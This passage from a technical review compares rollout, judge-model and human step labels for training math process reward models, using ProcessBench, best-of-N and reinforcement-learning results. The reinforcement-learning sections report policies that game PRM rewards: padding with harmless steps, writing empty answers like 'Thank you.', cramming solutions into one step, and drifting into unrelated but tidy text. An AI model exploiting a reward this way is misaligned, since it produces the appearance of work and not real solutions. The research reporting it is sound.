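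The GSM8K result is based on few cases. The rollout-trained PRM located 129 of the 207 errors, and the human-trained one located 110. But the team's earlier PRM, trained on hard rollout labels for about 500,000 problems, did even better on GSM8K, with an F1 of 77.0.

Zhang and colleagues take the gap between the two rollout sets, 28.9 against 40.1, as a sign that more rollout data helps. The earlier run casts doubt on this, because it used at least three million solutions and averaged only 40.2. The two sets also differ in their problems, solution writers and completers, as well as in size.

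### Missed errors and false alarms

The two PRMs trained on rollout labels do badly on olympiad problems, but in different ways. The next table lists the two accuracies used to compute F1.

| Training data | GSM8K: first errors located | GSM8K: correct solutions passed | OlympiadBench: first errors located | OlympiadBench: correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels, *Math-Shepherd* | 46.4% | 95.9% | 7.4% | 93.8% |
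| Rollout labels, the team's own | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge labels, same solutions | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* accepts almost every solution. On Omni-MATH, it located about 30 of 759 errors. The PRM trained on the team's own rollouts located somewhat more, but it also rejected about 199 of the 339 correct OlympiadBench solutions. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, the second PRM scores higher on OlympiadBench. With an arithmetic mean, the first would score higher, at 50.6 versus 27.0.

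The false alarms fit Ding and colleagues' finding that rollout labels tend to place an error too early when the completer rarely solves the problem. A PRM trained on such labels could learn to mark correct steps as wrong on hard problems. This would lower its ProcessBench score on both correct and flawed solutions, since flagging a step before the real error also counts as a miss. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

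Of the better PRMs, the one trained on judge labels was the least prone to flag errors. On OlympiadBench, it raised false alarms on 3% of correct solutions, compared with 13% for the human-trained PRM, but it also located fewer errors. On MATH, it located 33.5% of errors, compared with 35.2% for the PRM trained on rollout labels for the same solutions, so the judge-trained PRM's higher F1 there is due entirely to fewer false alarms.

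A PRM's strictness depends partly on the score below which a step counts as wrong, which a user can change. Zheng and colleagues adjusted this cut-off for two PRMs from the company Skywork. Choosing the best cut-off for each problem set raised the larger PRM's F1 from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. If the Qwen team's PRMs respond similarly, a better cut-off would not close a 31-point gap.

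Rollout labels are weakest on solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Of the 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench, the *Math-Shepherd*-trained PRM located the error in 1.2%, or about three. The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels located it in 28.2%, close to its 29.8% on all flawed Omni-MATH solutions. PRM800K probably has few such solutions, but what the PRM learned from solutions with wrong answers evidently applies to them too.

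### How much of the difference comes from the labels

The rollout and judge labels can be compared directly because the problems, solutions and base model are the same. Training on this judge's labels made the PRM better at locating errors in hard problems than training on these completers' rollouts did, but worse at locating errors in easy ones. A different judge or completer could change the size of either gap.

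The lead of human labels is harder to interpret. PRM800K differs from the other sets in several ways, and some of the differences put human labels at a disadvantage:

- **Size.** The 860,000 solutions in the judge and rollout sets have several steps each, so they must carry several million labels, far more than PRM800K. (The 264,000 samples from PRM800K can't be whole solutions, since it has only about 75,000.)
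- **Problems.** PRM800K covers only MATH, yet its lead over rollout labels is largest on the olympiad sets.
- **Solution writers.** GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions. Qwen models wrote the solutions in the judge set and the team's rollout set, and eight of the twelve models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions are also from the Qwen family.

PRM800K's bias toward convincing wrong answers probably helped, because these solutions contain many errors that are hard to spot. The Qwen team sampled solutions from capable models without selecting for convincing wrong answers, so its data probably contains fewer errors. A PRM trained on data with few errors tends to accept too many wrong steps, as the judge-trained PRM does.

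These differences have opposing effects, so the 10-point lead over judge labels could be larger or smaller in a controlled comparison. That comparison would require relabeling the PRM800K solutions with rollouts and with a judge, then training the same base model on each version.

### The earlier ProcessBench comparison

Zheng and colleagues, also from the Qwen team, had reported a similar pattern a month earlier, when they introduced ProcessBench. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K, after removing every problem that also appears in ProcessBench, and compared it with the open PRMs of the time. Their PRM averaged 56.5, and the best of the others, Skywork-PRM-7B, averaged 42.1. The original *Math-Shepherd* PRM averaged 31.5, and two RLHFlow PRMs, which used a similar method, averaged 28.4 and 26.6.

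The PRM800K-trained model has the same scores in both papers and is evidently the same model, so the earlier result does not independently support the later one. The open PRMs also started from different base models, so more than their labels varied. Skywork-PRM-7B, which was also built on Qwen2.5-Math, did slightly better than the PRM trained on human labels on GSM8K (70.8 against 68.2) but scored only 22.9 on OlympiadBench.

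Together, the two papers rule out an outdated base model as the explanation for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's weakness. When Zhang and colleagues trained the newer Qwen model on the *Math-Shepherd* data, it scored 28.9, slightly below the original PRM's 31.5.

Zheng and colleagues also prompted ordinary language models to act as critics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 in this role, so most of the human-trained PRM's ability to locate errors came from its training. That PRM was the best small PRM in this comparison, but larger models outscored it without special training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached 61.2 with a majority vote over eight attempts, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached 87.9.

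### Experiments that keep the solutions fixed

Later teams have changed the labels while keeping the solutions, though none has repeated the full comparison. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the *Math-Shepherd* solutions and the same Qwen base model, but replaced the rollout labels by labelling every step correct if the final answer was right and every step wrong if it wasn't. In Maya's pen problem, this method would label even the correct first step wrong. Their PRM averaged 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for the Qwen team's PRM trained on the rollout labels.

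The team also changed the training objective, so the result doesn't show that these crude labels are better. Their PRM divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a third option, called the buffer. When a step is labeled "right", the objective usually pushes only the combined probability of "right" and the buffer toward 1, so the PRM can put probability on the buffer when there is reason to doubt the label. The last step, whose correctness most closely tracks that of the final answer, has no buffer and gets more weight in training.

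The team tested these changes on a fifth of the data. The PRM averaged 28.5 with neither change, 34.3 with the buffer, and 49.1 with both the buffer and the extra weight on the last step. The large gain therefore came from the objective. With ordinary training, labels copied from the final answer did about as well on average as rollout labels had done on the full data (28.5 against 28.9), though rollout labels were far ahead on GSM8K and behind on Omni-MATH.

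*FreePRM* also gives reason to be cautious about small differences. The average was 49.1 with 20% of the data, then 41.7, 44.3, 46.4 and 53.0 with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. More data shouldn't make a PRM worse, so much of this movement is probably chance. The objective has a random element that may make training less stable than usual, but a gap of a few points between two single runs is weak evidence in any case.

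Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, give the clearest evidence that better labels produce a better PRM. They had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judge the steps. They varied only the judging procedure. A PRM trained on labels from a single judgment per solution reached an F1 of 63.9, compared with 67.5 when the labels came from a majority vote over sixteen judgments of each step.

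To check the labels, the team marked 788 steps by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their marks agreed with the single judgments on 76% of steps and with the votes on 89%. Voting thus cut the share of disagreements from 24% to 11%, which improved the PRM by 3.6 points.

In a third version, the judge was also given the correct final answer, and the resulting PRM scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues think the answer distracted the judge, leading it to approve faulty steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. Rollout labels have much the same weakness. But the 1.1-point gap between this PRM and the one trained on voted labels is small, and Rahman and colleagues did not compare either kind of judge label with rollout or human labels.

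In the experiment closest to the missing one, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*) used the PRM800K solutions to train two PRMs from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one with the human labels and one without labels. For the second, they inserted plus and minus signs after the steps to represent a guess about where the first error was, and measured the probability the base model assigned to those signs. They scored about 13 solutions together so that the model could use earlier ones as examples. The PRM learned to propose the error positions to which the base model assigned the highest probability.

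This PRM, trained without labels, averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with about 37 when the base model scored each solution separately. It found the human-marked first error in only 33% of the flawed PRM800K solutions. The paper gives no ProcessBench score for the PRM trained on human labels. The two PRMs were about equally good at choosing among answers, but that doesn't show they were equally good at locating errors. The Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 on ProcessBench with a base model half the size. This suggests human labels still helped, although that base model was specialised in mathematics.

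When Gadetsky and colleagues used the two PRMs as rewards for training other models, the models rewarded by the human-trained PRM soon learned to write empty or nonsensical answers, which it rated highly. With the unlabelled PRM, two of the three models trained to the end without exploiting the reward, and the third learned to stop after one sensible step. The team then trained a PRM in the ordinary way on labels produced by the unlabelled one, and the empty answers did not recur. The problem therefore seems to come from what the PRM learned from the human labels, not from the training method.

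### Other base models and newer labels

Evidence from other base models also mostly favours PRM800K over *Math-Shepherd*, but little of it measures how well models locate errors. Sun, Du and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on random subsets of both. Their own improved rollout set beat *Math-Shepherd* at every size they tried, and PRM800K beat that set once the PRM800K subset exceeded 500,000 labels. At that size, human labels therefore beat an equal number of *Math-Shepherd* labels, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. But they tested the model on choosing among 128 answers, not on locating errors. Yang and colleagues also tested models on choosing among answers, and found that a million judge-labelled examples gave consistently better results than a million rollout-labelled ones.

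*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares how well several PRMs trained in the same set-up locate errors. It reports a very low ProcessBench F1 for the one trained on inferred "pseudo labels", and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this task.

How a PRM uses its labels can matter more than how many it has. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained an ordinary PRM on all of PRM800K, which they count as 712,000 labels. They also had another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of PRM800K solutions, and kept 1,000 whose verdict on every step matched the human labels. A PRM trained to write such checks needed only about 8,000 human labels and beat the ordinary one by up to 8 points on ProcessBench.

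The 56.5 from PRM800K reflects only one way of training on human labels, and a PRM trained differently on them can score much higher. *R-PRM* (2025), whose PRM reasons about a step before judging it, scored 58.1 with 64,000 training samples and 65.2 with 285,000.

PRMs trained on labels from better judges have also overtaken it. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 75.0. The Qwen team's ranking therefore applies to the labellers they used, and does not show that people will always produce better training labels than a model.

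### Harder tests

ProcessBench is no longer difficult for the strongest evaluators, and a PRM that does well on it may still fail on newer work. Scores can be much lower on *Hard2Verify*, an olympiad-level test from Pandit and colleagues. The table compares F1 for locating the first error on both tests.

| Evaluator | ProcessBench | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
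| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a critic | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted as a critic | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The first two are the Qwen team's released PRMs, trained on solutions where rollouts and a judge agreed about the error. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the larger PRM beats it on both tests. A PRM can therefore become better at locating errors than the model that helped label its data, at least when a second source filters the labels.

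Pandit and colleagues also report the ordinary average of the two accuracies, which we can combine with F1 to calculate both. For the Llama model, they are about 98% and 1%, which fits the paper's finding that weak evaluators approve nearly everything. For the larger Qwen PRM, they are about 56% and 28%, so it raised false alarms on at least 44% of correct solutions, whichever figure applies to them. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, it raised false alarms on 21% of correct solutions.

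This test included none of the four PRMs from the Qwen team's label comparison, so it does not show whether human labels keep their lead on such problems. The strongest evaluator was GPT-5, a prompted critic, which scored 69.7, but it was also one of the three models that wrote the solutions. Rollout labels would be hard to extend to these problems because 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended questions, which usually have no short final answer to check a rollout against.

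## Why does choosing among answers rank the labels differently?

The claim that automatic labels beat human ones comes from a best-of-N test. In 2023, *Math-Shepherd* compared its rollout-label PRM with one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. A version of Llama 2 70B wrote up to 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, and the rollout-label PRM picked a correct answer more often than the PRM800K one. With 256 answers, the rollout-label PRM was right on 44.5% of the problems, compared with 39.4% for a majority vote. The paper shows the PRM800K model's result only as a curve.

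The paper gives two explanations. GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions, while the test answers came from an open Llama model, so the human labels were for a different kind of solution from those being tested. The rollout set was also four times larger than PRM800K. Because of the mismatch between the models, the paper leaves open how much the noise in its own labels matters and leaves a full comparison of human and automatic labels to later work.

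A later result on MATH, by contrast, favors human labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and had it choose among 1,024 answers from a DeepSeek model. It picked a right answer on 62.6% of MATH problems, against 58.1% for an earlier PRM trained on rollout labels and 57.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, the rollout-label PRM did better, at 93.0% against 91.6%. The human labels were therefore useful for choosing among answers from a model other than GPT-4. But the human-label PRM started from a newer mathematics model, which could explain its lead on MATH.

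### Four label sets within two points

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the missing comparison, using the same four PRMs they tested on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each problem in seven test sets, and each PRM chose the answer with the highest product of step scores. The table gives the share of problems answered correctly, averaged over the seven sets and separately for two of them.

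| How the answer was chosen | Average | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels, the team's own | 65.9% | 41.9% | 43.6% |
| Judge labels, same solutions | 65.3% | 39.0% | 43.7% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 64.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Rollout labels, *Math-Shepherd* | 64.3% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 41.2% | 44.4% |
| A perfect chooser | 74.7% | 49.3% | 59.6% |

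Human labels ranked first on ProcessBench but third at choosing among answers, behind the team's own rollout labels. But only 1.6 points separate the best and worst of the four PRMs on this task, compared with almost 28 on ProcessBench, and none beats a majority vote.

The team's rollout labels lead human labels by one point, and more than two thirds of that lead comes from Minerva Math, where the difference is 13 of 272 problems. On OlympiadBench, the human labels are slightly ahead.

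The team's earlier training run suggests that a one-point gap on this test means little. PRMs trained on hard labels and on soft labels from the same rollouts scored equally on ProcessBench, but averaged 65.5% and 64.4%, respectively, on this test. Switching between hard and soft labels thus changed the average about as much as replacing rollout labels with human labels.

The ranking of the two public datasets also changes between tests. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the eight answers, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data averaged 69.5% and the one trained on PRM800K averaged 69.4%. With 64 answers from the smaller model, on a partly different group of test sets, the averages were 54.9% and 55.2%, respectively. Majority voting scored higher than both PRMs in each comparison.

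Gadetsky and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a larger group of PRMs. Ten PRMs each chose among eight answers on three test sets, and all ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, where a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. An RLHFlow PRM with a ProcessBench F1 of 26.6 averaged 60.0%, and a Qwen PRM with an F1 of 73.5 averaged 60.6%.

Part of the reason is that the evaluator often has little influence on the result. In the Qwen test, about a quarter of the problems, averaged over the sets, had no correct answer among the eight. On GSM8K, a majority vote scored 96.7% and a perfect evaluator would have scored 98.1%, so a PRM could improve on the vote by at most 1.4 points.

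### Right answers with wrong steps

The gaps are small enough that the order could change by chance, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the reversal also has a systematic cause. Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so an evaluator that detects a flawed step may reject an answer that best-of-N counts as correct.

Suppose a model writes two solutions to the problem of Maya's pens, and both wrongly give the change as 6 dollars. The first continues with 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and gets the wrong answer. The second continues with 6 ÷ 2 = 4, a second mistake that cancels the first, and gets the right answer. A PRM that judges correctness might score the steps of the first solution 0.98, 0.05 and 0.10, and those of the second 0.98, 0.05 and 0.02. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.0049 and 0.00098, so the PRM picks the first solution, which has fewer mistakes, and the test counts this as a failure because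 the final answer is wrong. An evaluator that only recognises 4 as a likely answer picks the second solution and passes.

The PRM still picks a right answer if a third solution is sound, because it will score that solution highest. It is at a disadvantage when every solution in the sample that reaches the right answer has a flaw in its reasoning. This should happen more often on hard problems, where such flawed solutions are common.

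Rollout labels suit the best-of-N test because of how they treat the last step of a solution. Nothing is left to continue after that step, so its rollout label depends only on whether the final answer is right, which is also what an ORM learns and what best-of-N measures. At the last step, a PRM trained on rollout labels therefore learns to predict whether the answer is right, while a PRM trained on human labels learns to judge whether the step itself is correct.

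ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the error. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on PRM800K did so 38.2% of the time, and the one trained on rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd* did so 3.8% of the time. The GSM8K part of that average rests on only seven solutions, but counting all 521 equally gives similar rates, about 33% and 4%. By either measure, the PRM trained on rollout labels accepts nearly all of these solutions.

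An outcome reward model (ORM) shows even more clearly that a model can choose answers well while finding errors poorly. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter ORM averaged 68.9% on the best-of-8 test, against 69.3% for the team's PRM of the same size. With 64 answers to choose from, the ORM was ahead, at 60.5% against 59.2%. But on ProcessBench, where the team had the ORM score partial solutions, its F1 was 38.9, about half the PRM's 78.3.

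Tolerance of flawed solutions can't fully explain the ranking, because the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data would then have come first of the four, and it came last. Finding errors and choosing answers can also improve together. The Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on solutions where rollouts and a judge agreed, located 53.9% of the errors in solutions with correct final answers and averaged 67.6% on best-of-8. It beat the majority vote and all four PRMs in the label comparison.

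### How to combine the step scores

Best-of-N results also depend on how the tester turns the step scores into one score. Multiplying them penalises long solutions. Five steps that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.77, and ten give 0.60, even if all of them are correct. Taking the minimum avoids this because it uses only the lowest step score. A third option is to use only the last step's score.

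The choice can reverse the ranking of the label sources. The table gives best-of-8 averages for the two Qwen PRMs trained on public data.

| Training data | Model that wrote the answers | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels, *Math-Shepherd* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Rollout labels, *Math-Shepherd* | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 69.3% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
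| Human labels, PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 68.6% | 69.4% | 69.2% |

With answers from the smaller model, rollout labels lead by 0.7 points if the last step's score decides which answer is chosen, and trail by 0.6 or 0.7 under the other rules. If each PRM uses the rule that suits it best, the averages are 65.4% and 65.6%. A comparison that applies one rule to every PRM therefore partly measures how well that rule suits each PRM.

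Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for PRMs trained on rollout labels, but the results in their appendix are mixed. With the larger answer model, their rollout-label PRM did no better with the last step than with the product. The original *Math-Shepherd* PRM did best with the minimum on the smaller model's answers, and two RLHFlow PRMs, also trained on rollouts, did best with the product. The last step is a sensible first choice for rollout labels, but a user should try all three rules on a sample of problems with known answers.

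The rule doesn't explain the 2023 result, because *Math-Shepherd* used the minimum, which was the best rule for PRM800K in the Qwen team's test with the smaller model.

Even the product and the minimum can depend on the last step. Both are low whenever any step scores badly, and for some PRMs the lowest-scoring step is often the one with the final answer. Zhang and colleagues checked which step scored lowest in each of the eight answers. For four released PRMs, including the original *Math-Shepherd* one, it was the last step in more than 40% of cases. The share was much lower for the team's own released PRMs.

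The team takes this as a sign that developers who tune PRMs for best-of-N turn them into outcome models. But the labels alone could produce the same pattern. If every earlier step allowed at least one successful rollout but the final answer was wrong, the hard rule labels only the last step negative. A PRM that learned its rollout labels perfectly would then score that step lowest, whichever test its developers tuned it for.

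### Which test suits which use

Best-of-N is the right test for someone who wants correct final answers and doesn't need the reasoning, provided that the test uses the same answer model and about the same number of answers as the real task. An evaluator can be too weak to help a strong answer model. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, using small reward models to choose among a 70-billion-parameter model's answers gave worse results than a majority vote. Xie and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight answers, the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM chose a correct one 71.9% of the time. Qwen's single most likely answer was correct 72.7% of the time, and a majority vote was correct 75.8% of the time.

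The vote should therefore always be the baseline, and it can also be part of the method. *Math-Shepherd* added up the PRM's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. For Llama 2 70B, this raised accuracy on MATH from 44.5% to 45.2%, but lowered it on GSM8K from 93.2% to 92.4%. The paper's explanation is that a vote helps when the PRM is weak for the task and hurts when the PRM is strong.

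If people will read or rely on the reasoning, as with a proof or a worked solution for a student, the evaluator has to find errors whether or not the answer is right. ProcessBench and similar tests measure this ability, but best-of-N results can be misleading about it.

Search is another use, and a prediction of success may be the better guide for it. Zhang and colleagues tested their released PRMs by having a model propose eight next steps at each point and keeping the one the PRM scored highest. The largest PRM reached 66.6% this way, about the same as the 66.5% their ORM reached by choosing among eight finished answers. They did not compare label sources in this setting, so the argument for success labels in search remains untested.

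### Labels as training rewards

When a PRM supplies the rewards for training a model, the model's answers shift toward ones the PRM scores higher, so the PRM soon has to score text unlike its own training data. Neither best-of-N nor ProcessBench tests this. *Math-Shepherd* shows a mild form of the problem. Before Mistral-7B was trained on the PRM's rewards, using the PRM to choose among its MATH answers was more accurate than majority vote (37.3% against 35.1%). After training, the model had improved, but the PRM's choices were less accurate than majority vote (41.1% against 42.3%). The paper suggests that the PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger model.

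Cheng and colleagues used a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, which normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. If three harmless steps get 0.9 each and a wrong fourth step gets −0.9, the first step's credit is 1.8, although the solution is wrong. A model can then increase its credit by writing more harmless steps, and theirs learned to discuss the problem without solving it. Training collapsed after about 25 updates. Crediting each step with the lowest reward from that step onward, here −0.9, kept training stable for much longer.

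With this change, rewards from the human-label PRM worked about as well as checking final answers. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five test sets with the PRM and 48.3% with answer checking, but the five PRM scores they list also average 48.3%. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems to the PRM rewards raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one 40-problem competition set, though the combination also did best with two other base models, beating the PRM alone by two to three points.

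The PRM alone still failed eventually. After about 270 updates, the model began to write empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The PRM scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, and these answers contain no mathematical errors. An evaluator can therefore be good at finding mistakes and still give high rewards to text that contains no attempt at a solution.

Gadetsky and colleagues made the most controlled comparison of label sources as rewards. They trained two PRMs on the PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and one without. The two scored almost the same on best-of-8, at 60.0% and 60.1%. When the human-label PRM was the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed into empty answers within 50 updates, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy after training. For the human-label PRM, it uses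 the last usable version of the model.

| Source of reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked final answers | 70.0% | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| PRM trained on human labels | 74.7% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| PRM trained without labels | 73.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |

Both PRMs gave better results than checked answers, so the human labels were useful before the collapse. Mixing in checked answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse for any of the three models, and the smallest collapsed sooner. Cheng and colleagues had proposed this remedy, but it failed here even though Gadetsky and colleagues used their code and settings. The base models of the PRMs differed, which may matter.

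Replacing the human labels stopped the empty answers but not all exploitation. When the team retrained the PRM on labels from the unlabelled PRM, the model learned to put its whole solution into one long step. The empty answers may have come from PRM800K's many neutral steps, such as restatements of the problem. If training counts these as correct, the PRM learns to accept steps with little content. The team did not test this explanation, and its experiment included no rollout labels.

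Other label sources have their own failures. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts gave steadily higher rewards while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. *PAPO* (2026) used step scores from a judge model and found that answers to harder problems became two to three times longer. On one number theory problem, all three sampled answers drifted into the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors. The judge apparently still scored them well because they were neatly formatted and looked mathematical. These experiments used different tasks and training methods, so they don't show which label source is the most robust.

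A developer can also use a PRM more cautiously, to select training examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, sampled 16 answers per problem, kept the one that the PRM scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on those. They compared three ways of turning the same kind of rollouts into labels. Besides hard and soft labels, they used

$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-p+p\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

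where $p$ is the share of successful rollouts and $\eta$ sets how generous the label is. As $\eta$ approaches 0, $r$ approaches the soft label $p$. As $\eta$ grows, $r$ approaches 1 for any step with at least one success, which is the hard label. With two successes in eight, $p$ is 0.25, and $r$ is about 0.48 for $\eta = 2$ and 0.91 for $\eta = 15$.

A Mistral model rose from 28.6% on MATH to 30.1% with soft labels, 32.0% with hard labels and 32.8% with the intermediate ones. A DeepSeek model rose from 42.8% to 43.2%, 43.6% and 44.2%, respectively. The three label types ranked in the same order for both models, but the experiment did not include human or judge labels. The team also lacked the computing power to test the PRMs as rewards in full reinforcement learning.

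For problems with checkable answers, rollout labels may also duplicate information that training already provides. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) analyses GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the rest. It proves that GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to training with step rewards estimated from the model's own rollouts. When several answers share an opening, their average result shows how promising that opening is, much as a soft label would. These implicit rewards come from the current model, so they don't go out of date as it improves. Correctness labels could add most by distinguishing sound solutions from those that reach the right answer by luck, which the implicit rewards can't do.

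## What do labels from a judge model add?

Telling a sound solution from one that reached the right answer by luck requires reading the steps. A judge model does this much faster than people and, unlike rollouts, doesn't need a known answer. But a judge can only mark the errors it finds, so it must already be fairly good at the task the PRM is supposed to learn.

### How a judge labels a solution

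Khalifa and colleagues gave the model the problem and the solution, one step per line, and instructed it to critique each step in turn, end each critique with "correct" or "incorrect", and stop at the first wrong step. On Maya's pen problem, a good judge would label step 1 correct, write that 20 − 12 is 8 rather than 6, label step 2 incorrect and stop. A program then extracts the labels from the critiques.

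Some failures are easy to detect, such as an output with no usable verdict. Khalifa and colleagues got many of these when they tried reasoning models as judges on the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. Some models started solving the problem themselves, and others repeated the same sentences until they reached the length limit. Changing a few words of the prompt could also move F1 by 3 or 4 points.

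A developer can discard outputs that contain no verdict, but wrong verdicts look the same as correct ones. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model checked a flawed geometry solution. It flagged a symmetry argument as not properly explained and one step as possibly describing a line inaccurately, but still accepted the solution "with some reservations".

### What the labels inherit

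Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that Zhang and colleagues used, has been tested on ProcessBench, which shows how often it misses the first error. For each evaluator, the table gives the share of first errors it located and its average F1.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8% | 46.3% | 38.7% | 36.6% | 61.2 |
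| 7B PRM trained on all the judge's labels | 44.0% | 33.5% | 24.7% | 22.3% | 46.5 |
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 53.1% | 48.0% | 35.7% | 29.8% | 56.5 |
| Released 7B PRM, filtered labels | 72.0% | 68.0% | 55.7% | 55.2% | 73.5 |
| Released 72B PRM, filtered labels | 78.7% | 74.2% | 67.9% | 64.8% | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a critic | 88.9% | 83.5% | 80.2% | 74.8% | 87.9 |

On the two olympiad-level sets, the judge located fewer than 40% of the errors but passed more than 90% of the correct solutions, so its usual mistake is approving a bad step. When it misses an error in the training data, the bad step gets a positive label, which trains the PRM to approve similar steps.

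The PRM trained on all the judge's labels located even fewer errors than the judge did. One likely reason is that the judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict, while the PRM produces a score directly. The judge's 61.2 also comes from a vote over eight attempts, so a single reading of each training solution would probably have been less accurate.

### Keeping only the labels that rollouts confirm

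Zhang and colleagues improved the judge's labels with a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the judge label and the rollout label place the first error at the same step. In the pen problem, suppose two of eight rollouts from the wrong step 2 still reach the right answer, while every rollout from step 3 fails. The hard rule then places the first error at step 3, but the judge places it at step 2, so the filter discards the solution.

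Agreement is useful evidence only if the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose that on flawed solutions the judge is right 40% of the time and the rollouts 45%, independently. Both are then right on 18% of solutions and both wrong on 33%. If they give the same wrong label in 20% of the cases where both are wrong, the filter keeps about 25% of the solutions, and 73% of those have the right label. If they give the same wrong label in 70% of those cases, perhaps because both tend to miss the same subtle errors, only 44% of the labels it keeps are right, which is no better than using the rollouts alone.

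About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. The PRM trained on those solutions located errors far better than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge labels. On best-of-8, the three PRMs scored almost the same. So the filter reduced the amount of training data needed, but on this dataset it did not produce a better PRM than the judge's labels alone.

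For the released PRMs, the filter kept about 1.5 million solutions from a larger pool of 3 million. The 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5, about 27 points higher than the PRM trained on the smaller filtered set. The larger set has more than four times as many solutions, and newer models wrote some of them, but the paper does not test how much either difference contributed.

The released 7B PRM used no human step labels, but it also beat the one trained on PRM800K by 17 points, starting from the same base model. This is good evidence that a large filtered set can replace PRM800K for this purpose. It doesn't show that one filtered label is more useful than one human label, because the filtered set was several times larger and its solutions came from the same model family as most of those in ProcessBench. The PRM also raised false alarms on 17% of the correct solutions in Omni-MATH,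 compared with 9% for its judge.

### How a PRM can beat its judge

A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained partly on labels from a judge model ten times its size ended up 12 points ahead of the judge. This is partly because its training also used rollouts, which added information from the known answers. The PRM also started from a model specialised in mathematics, while the judge was a general-purpose model.

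A PRM can also improve on its labels without outside help if the judge's errors are scattered. Suppose the judge catches a certain mistake in nine solutions but misses it in a tenth. A PRM that treats similar steps alike will reject the step in all ten, including the one the judge mislabeled. If the judge misses that mistake every time, the PRM has no labels from which to learn that the step is wrong.

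Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, turn this idea into a bound on the PRM's error:

$$e \le \frac{d - \alpha(2c'-1) + 2c'\alpha\rho}{1-2c'\alpha}$$

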